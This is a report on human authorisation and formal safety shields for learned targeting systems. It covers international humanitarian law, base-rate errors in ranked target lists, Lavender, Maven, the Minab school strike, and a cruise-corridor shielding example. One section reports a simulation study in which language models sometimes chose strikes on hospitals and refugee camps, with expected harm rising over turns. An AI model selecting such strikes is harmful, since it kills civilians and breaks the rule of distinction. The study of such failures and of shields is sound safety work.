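# Human authorisation and safety shielding for learned decision systems in military targeting

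## Targeting decisions, learned systems and the law of attack

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. Armed forces do it with staffs of intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders. Some now also use *learned decision systems*, which are software whose scores, rankings or choices come from a model fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. A learned decision system that orders people, objects or options by a score is a *ranking system*. Learned decision systems can sift more images, signals and records than any staff could review, but they can also fail in ways that the staff do not notice until after the harm is done.

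*International humanitarian law* (IHL), which many armed forces call the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict and limits whom and what a force may attack. States wrote its main rules on attack into a treaty in 1977, long before armed forces used machine learning, but those rules apply equally to an attack that began with a computer's suggestion.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle but divide it into different phases. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several published doctrines into four phases: goals, identification of targets, execution of the mission, and assessment. The US doctrine for joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), has six, which makes it easier to see where software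 is used. In both versions, staffs run phases at the same time and return to earlier ones.

The cycle begins when a commander sets objectives and issues guidance on which targets have priority, what counts as identification, which actions subordinates may take, and who else may validate a target or approve the priority list. *Rules of engagement*, a force's own orders on when, where and how its members may use force, apply throughout and are often stricter than the law. A military lawyer advises the commander on both the rules and the law. Learned software has little part in this phase so far. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use for setting higher aims mostly an aspiration, although wargaming software may influence those aims indirectly.

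In the second phase, target development and prioritisation, staff study possible targets and decide their order of priority. Most of the learned components are used in this phase. Detection picks something out of an image or a signal, and classification assigns it to a type. Scoring gives it a number, such as a measure of how closely a person's recorded habits resemble those of people already under suspicion, and ranking sorts the candidates by that number. Forces reportedly already use such software to nominate and prioritise targets.

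A place on a target list has no legal meaning. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), a candidate target list holds entities that nobody has yet validated, and staff can move them to the lists from which commanders choose only after validation. The doctrine cautions that even then, the word "target" does not mean that an attack would be lawful. Someone must make a legal assessment before any engagement.

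Planners next match means to targets, a phase that American doctrine calls capabilities analysis. Software can suggest a match, and one US start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Planners also need a collateral damage estimate, which approximates the casualties and destruction that an operation might inadvertently cause. Blanchard and Bruun report that some commentators think learned software could improve these estimates, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure. But if the software misses the civilians in a building, an officer who relies on it will misjudge the risk to them.

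The fourth phase is the commander's decision and the assignment of forces, and in the fifth, units plan in detail and carry out the attack. At some point in this process, a particular person, the *authorising officer*, approves a particular attack. The decision is rarely made at a single moment, because analysts, planners and software designers have all narrowed what the officer sees by the time the request arrives. During execution, learned software can follow a target and alert operators to its location. In the last phase, staff assess what the attack did, sometimes using software to help judge the damage, and their findings shape the next round.

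The time available for checking depends on the kind of targeting. In *JP 3-60*, *deliberate* targeting deals with known targets against which staff have planned action in advance. *Dynamic* targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which staff did not select in the current cycle, and usually takes place within the 24-hour period of operations already under way. Approving a ranking that analysts have had days to examine is very different from approving one that reaches an officer in the middle of an operation, even if the same model produced both.

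### Labels, ranked lists and executed actions

A learned system may output a label or a ranked list, or it may execute an action. Suppose software finds 60 vehicles in images of an area and labels one of them "military lorry", with a score of 0.85. The label is a factual claim that an analyst with a better image can check.

Now suppose the software ranks all 60 vehicles and shows a staff officer the first ten. The list is harder to check than the label because the officer doesn't see the other 50 vehicles and the ranking depends on what the designers decided to score. Every label on the screen could be correct and the list could still be a poor guide. Blanchard and Bruun observe that prioritising software influences which potential targets its users see at all.

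If the software instead sends a command to a weapon and the weapon fires, the output is an executed action. Once the strike has landed, nobody can reverse it the way an analyst can correct a label or reorder a list.

Labels and lists come from a *decision support system*, software that can describe a situation, forecast what will happen or recommend a course of action while a person takes the decision. Not all such systems use machine learning; older ones run on rules written by experts. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, describes how such a weapon works. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, movement or some other signal,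 and it applies force when the measurements fit a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably does not know, exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

Autonomy and learning are separate properties. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by their autonomy in selecting targets and applying force to them. A landmine meets this definition without any learning, but autonomy in navigation alone is not enough. A ranking system used by an analyst may be a very large learned model with no weapon attached.

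The two kinds of system also cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same error by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. An *advisory role* is an arrangement in which a system's output cannot cause an attack unless a person acts on it.

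The American Patriot air-defence missile system shows how small the difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon system can be. Blanchard and Bruun describe its manual mode and its "auto-fire" mode. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, but a human operator must still decide to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the selected target by itself. Switching to auto-fire removes the operator's approval and makes the Patriot an autonomous weapon system, without requiring a better model or a new missile.

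A system's category therefore depends as much on configuration, command and rules of engagement as on engineering, and a manufacturer's description cannot settle it in advance. How the software is connected to weapons also matters. In some experimental programmes, developers have linked decision support software to fire-control systems so that it cues a weapon automatically, which leaves fewer steps between an output and its consequences.

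*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation more than its reliability warrants, can also turn an approval step into a formality. Blanchard and Bruun argue that if operators under time pressure approve whatever appears, forces are using the decision support system as a de facto autonomous weapon. Their argument concerns what could happen, and evidence about how operators behave is needed to show how often it does.

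### The rules of attack

The principal treaty on the law of attack is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 for international armed conflicts. Article 49 defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the same rules apply to a battery that only returns fire as to a bomber.

Under the basic rule of distinction, in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which are those not aimed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon or method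 that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

Whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on facts that no sensor records. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he steals them for personal gain but loses it, for as long as the act lasts, if he steals them to help the enemy, and a camera above the base would show the same thing in both cases.

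For objects, Article 52 sets a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first part by its nature. A civilian lorry requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while that use lasts, so its classification can become wrong within hours.

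Article 50(1) of the Protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to consider that person a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Neither article specifies how much uncertainty counts as doubt, for example whether 10 per cent is enough, so the designers of a system that outputs probabilities cannot take its threshold from the text.

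The law also protects combatants who are out of the fight (*hors de combat*). Article 41 covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The rule extends to a person whom the attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight in the circumstances, so failing to notice is not always an excuse.

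An attack on a proper military objective may still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack which may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged on what its planners could foresee beforehand. The ICRC counts reasonably foreseeable indirect effects as part of the expected harm and excludes speculative gains from the military advantage. The treaty gives no scale for weighing lives against military advantage, so someone has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

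Article 57, on precautions, turns these prohibitions into practical duties. Those conducting military operations must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military and not specially protected. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm, and refrain from any disproportionate attack. The attacking force must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, it must select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least, which a system that ranks objectives by military value alone does not help it do.

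The duties continue after an attack is approved. Under Article 57(2)(b), the force must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

### Who must obey, and where states disagree

These duties fall on people. Article 57 refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", wording broad enough to cover more than the officer who gives final approval. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and cannot delegate this determination to a machine. The duties also bind the parties to the conflict, both states and organised armed groups. States have a further duty under Article 36 to review new weapons before adopting them.

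According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. The absence of the United States and Israel matters here because their systems are prominent in public discussion of software in targeting.

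States outside the treaty remain subject to customary law, which binds them because states generally follow it and accept it as law. The ICRC's study of customary rules lists distinction as Rules 1 and 7, proportionality as Rule 14, the main precautions as Rules 15 to 19, and the protection of persons out of the fight as Rule 47. The study is evidence of custom but is not itself binding, so a state can accept that a customary rule exists and still contest the study's wording of it.

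For cases of doubt, the ICRC sets the Protocol's presumption of civilian status beside a more general formula, under which the attacker assesses the particular situation and asks whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. A state outside the Protocol could argue that only the general formula binds it. Both versions rule out attacking on a guess, but the presumption requires the attacker to assume civilian status if doubt remains, while the formula leaves the attacker to judge how much evidence is enough.

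States disagree on other points, whether or not they have joined the treaty. Some insist on assessing the military advantage of an attack "as a whole" rather than of its separate parts, which can make the same civilian harm look less excessive. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. For autonomous weapons, the meaning of "attack" is also disputed. Each strike could count as a separate attack, or everything after activation could count as one, and an attack could begin at activation or when something triggers the weapon. The ICRC counts each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, which would require the user to assess every possible strike in advance. The ICRC is also campaigning for a treaty to restrict these weapons, so its interpretation is a considered position in an open debate, not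 settled law.

Another disagreement directly affects software that works from target profiles. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a SIPRI study that drew on a workshop with 27 legal experts, found that some read "specific military objective" as allowing a class of targets, while others insist on one particular target when the weapon is autonomous. The broader reading would let a commander direct an autonomous weapon at "vehicles of this type", whereas the narrower one would require the commander to know which vehicle.

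### Three questions for any learned system

Anyone who puts a learned system into the targeting cycle must decide whether it may label, rank, recommend or act. According to Bruun and colleagues, states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to inform, support and partly carry out the judgements that IHL requires, and that such reliance has a limit, but they have not agreed where that limit lies.

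A *shield* is a separate component that runs alongside a learned decision system and blocks or replaces any proposed action that breaks a stated constraint. It enforces a *safety specification*, the formal statement of what must never, or must always, happen. The constraints use *predicates*, true-or-false statements about the world such as "a hospital lies within the blast radius". An *authorisation gate* is the point in the software past which no attack can proceed without valid human approval.

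A gate can establish that an officer pressed a button, but the law requires more. The remaining question is what the officer must know and have checked, and how free the officer must be to refuse, before the approval satisfies Article 57.

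## How learned systems rank targets, and what is known of those in use

The checks an officer must make before approving an attack depend on how the system came to suggest the target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems back to the 1970s, when developers built intricate decision trees by hand. An analyst could in principle follow such a tree branch by branch. Developers have since moved towards training models on data, and the reasons for a trained model's score are much harder to determine.

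### From records to a ranked list

A ranking begins with records, and Wood and colleagues mention images, video, audio, radar and thermal readings, telephone calls, emails and social-media posts among the possible inputs. Software turns the records on each candidate into a row of numbers, called features, so that it can compare every person or building on the same measurements. The row leaves out anything that was not recorded, including most of what is legally relevant about a person's intentions.

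To learn from these rows, a model needs examples with answers attached, called labels. A person can tell whether a photograph shows a lorry by looking at it, but a phone record doesn't show whether its owner is a combatant. That label has to come from an analyst's earlier judgement, an informant, or a membership list of uncertain date. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so a well-trained model reproduces the labellers' mistakes along with their knowledge. If the labellers counted police officers as fighters, the model will too, and testing it against labels from the same source will not reveal the problem.

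For each new candidate, the trained model computes a score, often between 0 and 1, that measures how closely the candidate resembles the examples labelled "combatant" or "military facility". The system then ranks the candidates by score. Someone must choose a cut-off score, called the *threshold*, and the system flags every candidate that scores above it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose a system scores 2,000 combatants and 98,000 civilians, and flags 90 per cent of the combatants (1,800 people) and 5 per cent of the civilians (4,900 people). Only 27 per cent of the 6,700 people on the resulting list are combatants.

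By the usual measure this system is very accurate. It classifies 94,900 of the 100,000 people correctly, almost 95 per cent, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. The list is poor because civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians produces more names than a high success rate among combatants. The share of combatants in the scored population is the *base rate*. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of combatants flagged and *f* the share of civilians flagged, then

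share of the list that is right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table applies the formula to four cases, all with 100,000 people and all invented.

| Base rate | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Length of list | Share of list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,800 (90%) | 4,900 (5%) | 6,700 | 27% |
| 2% | 1,800 (90%) | 980 (1%) | 2,780 | 65% |
| 2% | 1,200 (60%) | 980 (1%) | 2,180 | 55% |
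| 0.5% | 450 (90%) | 4,975 (5%) | 5,425 | 8% |

If the system flags only 1 per cent of civilians and still finds 90 per cent of combatants, 65 per cent of the people on its list are combatants. Achieving this normally takes a better model or better data. A stricter threshold on the same model removes some combatants from the list as well as civilians. In the table's 60 per cent row, the stricter threshold flags 3,920 fewer civilians than the original and misses 600 more combatants.

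Data alone cannot settle whether that exchange is worth making. It depends on what will happen to the people on the list, how much danger the missed combatants pose and, above all, how much risk to civilians the force will accept. These are questions for a commander and a legal adviser, and if they do not answer them, an engineer will do so in effect by leaving a default value in the software. Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, and a ranking above the threshold does not remove the doubt. Even on the best list in the table, about one entry in three is a civilian. Analysts might use such a list to decide where to look next, but it could not justify attacking anyone on it.

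A threshold can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If a headquarters asks for 100 names a day, the score of the hundredth name becomes the threshold. As analysts work through the highest-scoring candidates, that score falls and the proportion of civilians on the list rises.

### Calibration, changed conditions and feedback

An officer who sees a score of 0.9 will probably read it as a 90 per cent chance that the identification is right. That reading is correct only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that nine in ten candidates who score 0.9 are correctly identified. A model can rank candidates well without being calibrated. Squaring every score would keep the list in the same order but turn 0.9 into 0.81, and at most one of those numbers can be the true probability.

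Calibration can also fail when the base rate in use differs from the one in training. Developers often train on a balanced set because a model learns little from a set with hardly any combatants in it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the training examples were combatants and that a score of 0.9 was exactly right for that set. That score means odds of 9 to 1, and because the set was balanced, those odds came entirely from the evidence. In a population with 2 combatants for every 98 civilians, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to 1. The true probability is 16 per cent, but the screen still shows 0.9. Engineers can correct the score if they know the real base rate, but in a war zone they may have only a guess.

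Calibration also depends on the world looking as it did in training. Engineers call a departure from this *distribution shift*. Weather and camouflage can cause it by changing what a camera records. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software described below. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since, but at those rates an officer who had learned how far to trust it on clear days would have trusted it about twice as much as it deserved on bad ones.

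Changes in human behaviour may be harder to notice than changes in the weather. When fighting starts, civilians leave home, travel at odd hours, borrow phones and crowd into unfamiliar buildings. A model trained on data from before the fighting may have learned to associate some of those habits with combatants, in which case the war itself would raise civilians' scores. Military Times reported that Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told a congressional hearing that small changes in the inputs to statistical systems can produce substantially different outputs.

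Errors can also enter the training data. Suppose a force records everyone it strikes as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise, and engineers add those records to the next training set. If 1,000 of the new records came from the invented list on which 27 per cent of entries were right, about 730 of the added labels would be false. The retrained model would learn to score people like those 730 more highly, and a test against the new labels would show an improvement. The records would also omit combatants whom the system never flagged. Engineers can break this loop only with labels that do not depend on the system's output, so someone has to find out after a strike who was there. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked at the same hearing how far the Pentagon was doing this for its thousands of strikes. A Defense Department inspector general's review, released in May 2026, had found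 that funding for the department's civilian-harm data platform had ended.

### Lavender and Gospel

The public knows two Israeli systems mainly through accounts from people who worked with them. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender scores people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system had produced 100 in a single day during the 2021 fighting. These figures do not show how many of the 100 targets were correct.

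The fullest account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published in April 2024. It rests on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, early in the war that began in October 2023, the system marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

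According to these sources, the army allowed officers to adopt the system's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The remaining 10 per cent must be a share of the list, because wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the whole population would have meant marking some 230,000 people, far more than the 37,000 Lavender marked. Ten per cent of the list would be 3,700 people. The check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also has civilian branches, so a person whose name passed it was not necessarily a lawful target.

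Abraham's sources also described the problems with labels and thresholds set out above. One, who had worked with the team that trained the system, objected that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. Another said that the number of people marked changed constantly as the army moved the threshold, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff. If so, a 90 per cent success rate from one sample would not have held after the threshold changed.

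The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published the same month. It denied using any artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure give each name 20 seconds. But the denial that the software makes predictions contradicts what the officers said about ratings, and no outsider has been able to inspect the system.

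Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, judge that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted, in other words to its rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and do not discuss the evidence. Other writers have kept to the original claim, including Hehir (2026), who in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* describes operators in Gaza approving targets in "mere seconds".

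The correction matters more to the question of who is responsible for civilians being on the list than to the civilians themselves. When commanders accept a confidence level, they set a threshold. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the errors followed from a human decision, applied to thousands of people at once, about how many mistakes to tolerate. Such a decision is at least as serious as haste by individual officers.

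### The Maven Smart System

More is publicly known about the American system. Defense One (2026) traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in the 2010s to help analysts search huge quantities of video. Google did the early design work but withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, and the software company Palantir took over. Today's Maven Smart System combines object recognition in images with data from many other sources and presents the result to staff and commanders. It is a decision support system, but it covers most of the targeting cycle.

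The best-known figures for Maven's speed and staffing come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, the corps used Maven with 20 people and matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000. They also report that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Staffing fell by about the same factor, so the two figures may be one finding reported twice. Neither figure comes with an error rate, and a cell of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

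Several reports describe the addition of large language models, the software behind chatbots, to Maven. Defense One, correcting press accounts that had presented Anthropic's Claude as the system itself, identifies it as one part of Maven. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, adds that xAI's Grok is now part of Maven. What these models do there is less clear. An essay in War on the Rocks credits Maven "running Anthropic's Claude" with helping to generate and prioritise targets in Iran, but does not separate Claude's contribution from that of the other components. Wood and colleagues note that companies advertise language models for drafting reports and briefings. A model that summarises an intelligence file has a different effect from one that ranks targets, though a summary can still do harm if it leaves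 out the one old remark that contradicts the rest of the file.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested the whole system at full scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the United States and Israel together claimed 4,000 in the first four days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, said the software helped his staff process large amounts of information and that people kept the final decision on what to strike and when.

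The War on the Rocks essay divides a day by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That is the average interval between strikes, not a measurement of how long any officer spent on a target. Staff had been preparing the targets before the war, and they worked in parallel. If 50 teams (an invented number) had shared the work evenly, each could have spent 72 minutes on every target it handled that day. The Pentagon has not published how long the reviews took. The best evidence that they were too short comes from a single strike on the first morning.

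### The school at Minab

On 28 February, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times gives a toll of at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Defense One gives 175. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. In October 2026 its leaders planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public knows of the findings only through unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times carried.

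Some facts do not depend on those officials' accounts. ProPublica pointed out that the United States is the only party to the war known to possess Tomahawks. The building stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show that a wall separated the two by 2016, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings for games. The school had its own website. Anyone who checked a recent image to see whether the building was a school had a good chance of finding out.

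The officials explained why that did not happen. The main military intelligence database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven did much of the work in minutes. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine before the Pentagon cut Central Command's team from ten people to one.

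The officials made a narrower claim about AI's role than many headlines did. They said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If so, staff had been relying on a check the software did not yet perform.

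No published evidence shows that a learned model picked out the school, gave it a high score or moved it up the list. The site is said to have "emerged" as a recommended target, which could mean that either software or a person recommended it. Nor has anyone shown that Claude or another language model handled the file. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon about this in March, and it has yet to answer publicly. The New Indian Express, in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, likewise concludes that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

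Other explanations give the software a smaller role. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. His article appeared in March, six months before the officials' account of over-reliance. A contributor to Lawfare put more weight on the Pentagon's scrapping of civilian-protection practices. The officials who described over-reliance saw the strike as an accumulation of small failures, and they did not know whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the mistake.

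The officials described a label that was correct when someone recorded it but false by the time it was used, so classing the failure as either "human error" or "AI error" also misdescribes it. A better model or a stricter threshold would not have helped, because a ranking system ought to score a target highly when its input labels that target a naval headquarters. Maven seems to have changed how quickly the old label moved from the database to the target list, and how many people assumed that something else had checked it.

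The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this was worse than negligence, the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike, and another in Lamerd the same day, amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding is not binding, but it places the breach in the duty to verify targets, which rests on people whatever software they use.

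### Language models choosing strikes

The role of the language models inside Maven is unknown, so the nearest available evidence on how such models treat civilians comes from simulation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, all publicly available. Each model played all six nations in a fictional air war over 14 turns. On every turn, each nation received a summary of events and chose three actions from a fixed list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges, ports and power facilities, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. Each model ran 30 simulations, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for a total of 90.

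Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. He also gave each such target an expected number of civilian deaths, the average from three similar historical attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, for example, and one on a hospital as 210.

| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
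| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

All three models sometimes chose civilian targets. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, so even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes are little more than 1 per cent of the total. Choosing from the catalogue at random would have produced about 42. The models evidently avoided civilian targets, but not reliably, and a single deliberate attack on a hospital full of civilians violates the rule of distinction regardless of how many other choices are lawful.

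LLaMA struck civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini, while GPT-4o fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use targets, choosing about 15 to 17 such strikes in each simulation. These strikes are not unlawful in themselves, since a target such as a bridge may be a proper military objective, but someone has to weigh the expected civilian harm. The setting affected some results but not others. In otherwise identical scenarios, Gemini chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea.

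The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Across all models, the average expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model with a single question would miss this increase, and using a planning tool that revises its proposals over several days is more like the simulation than like such a test.

Drinkall acknowledges several limits to his results. Half the options in his catalogue were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and he did not vary the catalogue to test this. His death figures are rough and useful only for comparing models. He had no human players, so he could not compare the models with officers given the same catalogue. The three models are no longer new, and versions adapted for military use could behave better or worse. The models also acted as governments, whereas a decision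 support system would propose a strike to an officer who could refuse it.

Even so, a force that put one of these models into a planning tool could not have relied on the model itself to keep hospitals off the target list. In Drinkall's simulations, the hospital stayed in the catalogue on every turn, and no outside check prevented the model from choosing it.

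## How a shield restricts what a learned system can do

In Drinkall's simulations, an external check of a few lines of code could have deleted the strikes on civilian targets from the catalogue before every turn. A shield is a general version of that check. It is harder to build outside a simulation, because nobody supplies a catalogue with correct labels, the permissible actions change with the situation, and an action that looks harmless now can make a later violation unavoidable.

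Shielding comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically what a program or machine can and cannot do. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which software (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their shield uses only the observed situation and the agent's proposed action, so engineers can shield a model even if it is too complicated for anyone to inspect.

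### States, actions and specifications

In an invented example, an aircraft flies in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3, beside a cell 0 that it must never enter. At each step it may move one cell towards 0, hold its position or move one cell away. In cell 3, the end of the corridor, moving away has no effect. After each action, wind pushes the aircraft one cell towards 0 with probability 0.1.

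The aircraft's cell is the *state*, and the three moves are the *actions*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. A learned policy might send the aircraft on short routes past cell 0 because they save fuel. Researchers call the whole model, with its states, actions and probabilities of moving from one state to another, a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

The safety specification for the corridor is that the aircraft is never in cell 0. Alshiekh and colleagues write such statements in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", so the corridor's specification is G(cell > 0). Specifications can also describe sequences. One example in the paper is a hot-water tank whose valve must keep each new setting for three seconds to limit wear. The rule for closing it reads

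G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

or "whenever the valve is open and then closes, it stays closed for two more steps".

A shield can enforce a rule only if any violation would show up at a definite moment, as with "The aircraft never enters cell 0." It cannot enforce "Every complaint eventually receives an answer," because an answer could still come however long a complaint has waited. A shield could enforce this rule if it included a 30-day deadline.

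### Solving the safety game

Engineers compute the shield before the agent starts work. They begin with a model of the environment, which can be much less detailed than the real environment but must allow for everything that can happen in it. For the corridor, the model only needs to record that the wind may push the aircraft one cell after any move. They then write the specification, and software translates it into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state as soon as a violation occurs.

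Next, the software combines the model and the automaton into a game between two players. One player controls the environment and may choose any event the model allows, including the worst. The other controls the agent's actions and loses if the game ever reaches an error state. In the corridor example, the first player controls the wind. This version of the game does not use the 0.1 probability of a push, only whether a push is possible.

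To solve the game, the software starts with every state that does not itself violate the specification. It removes any state from which the opponent can force the game out of the set, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the agent can stay safe for ever. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies in that region.

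For the corridor, the set starts with cells 1, 2 and 3. From cell 1, moving away takes the aircraft to cell 2, or back to cell 1 if the wind blows. Both cells are in the set, so cell 1 stays in it, as do cells 2 and 3. The shield therefore permits only "away" in cell 1, "hold" or "away" in cell 2, and anything in cell 3.

Now suppose the wind can push the aircraft two cells. Even the most cautious action in cell 1, moving away, may then end in cell 0, so the software removes cell 1 from the winning region. A gust can carry the aircraft from cell 2 or cell 3 into cell 1 whatever action it takes, so the software removes those cells too, and the winning region is empty. No shield can guarantee that this aircraft stays out of cell 0, and the engineers learn this before anyone flies it.

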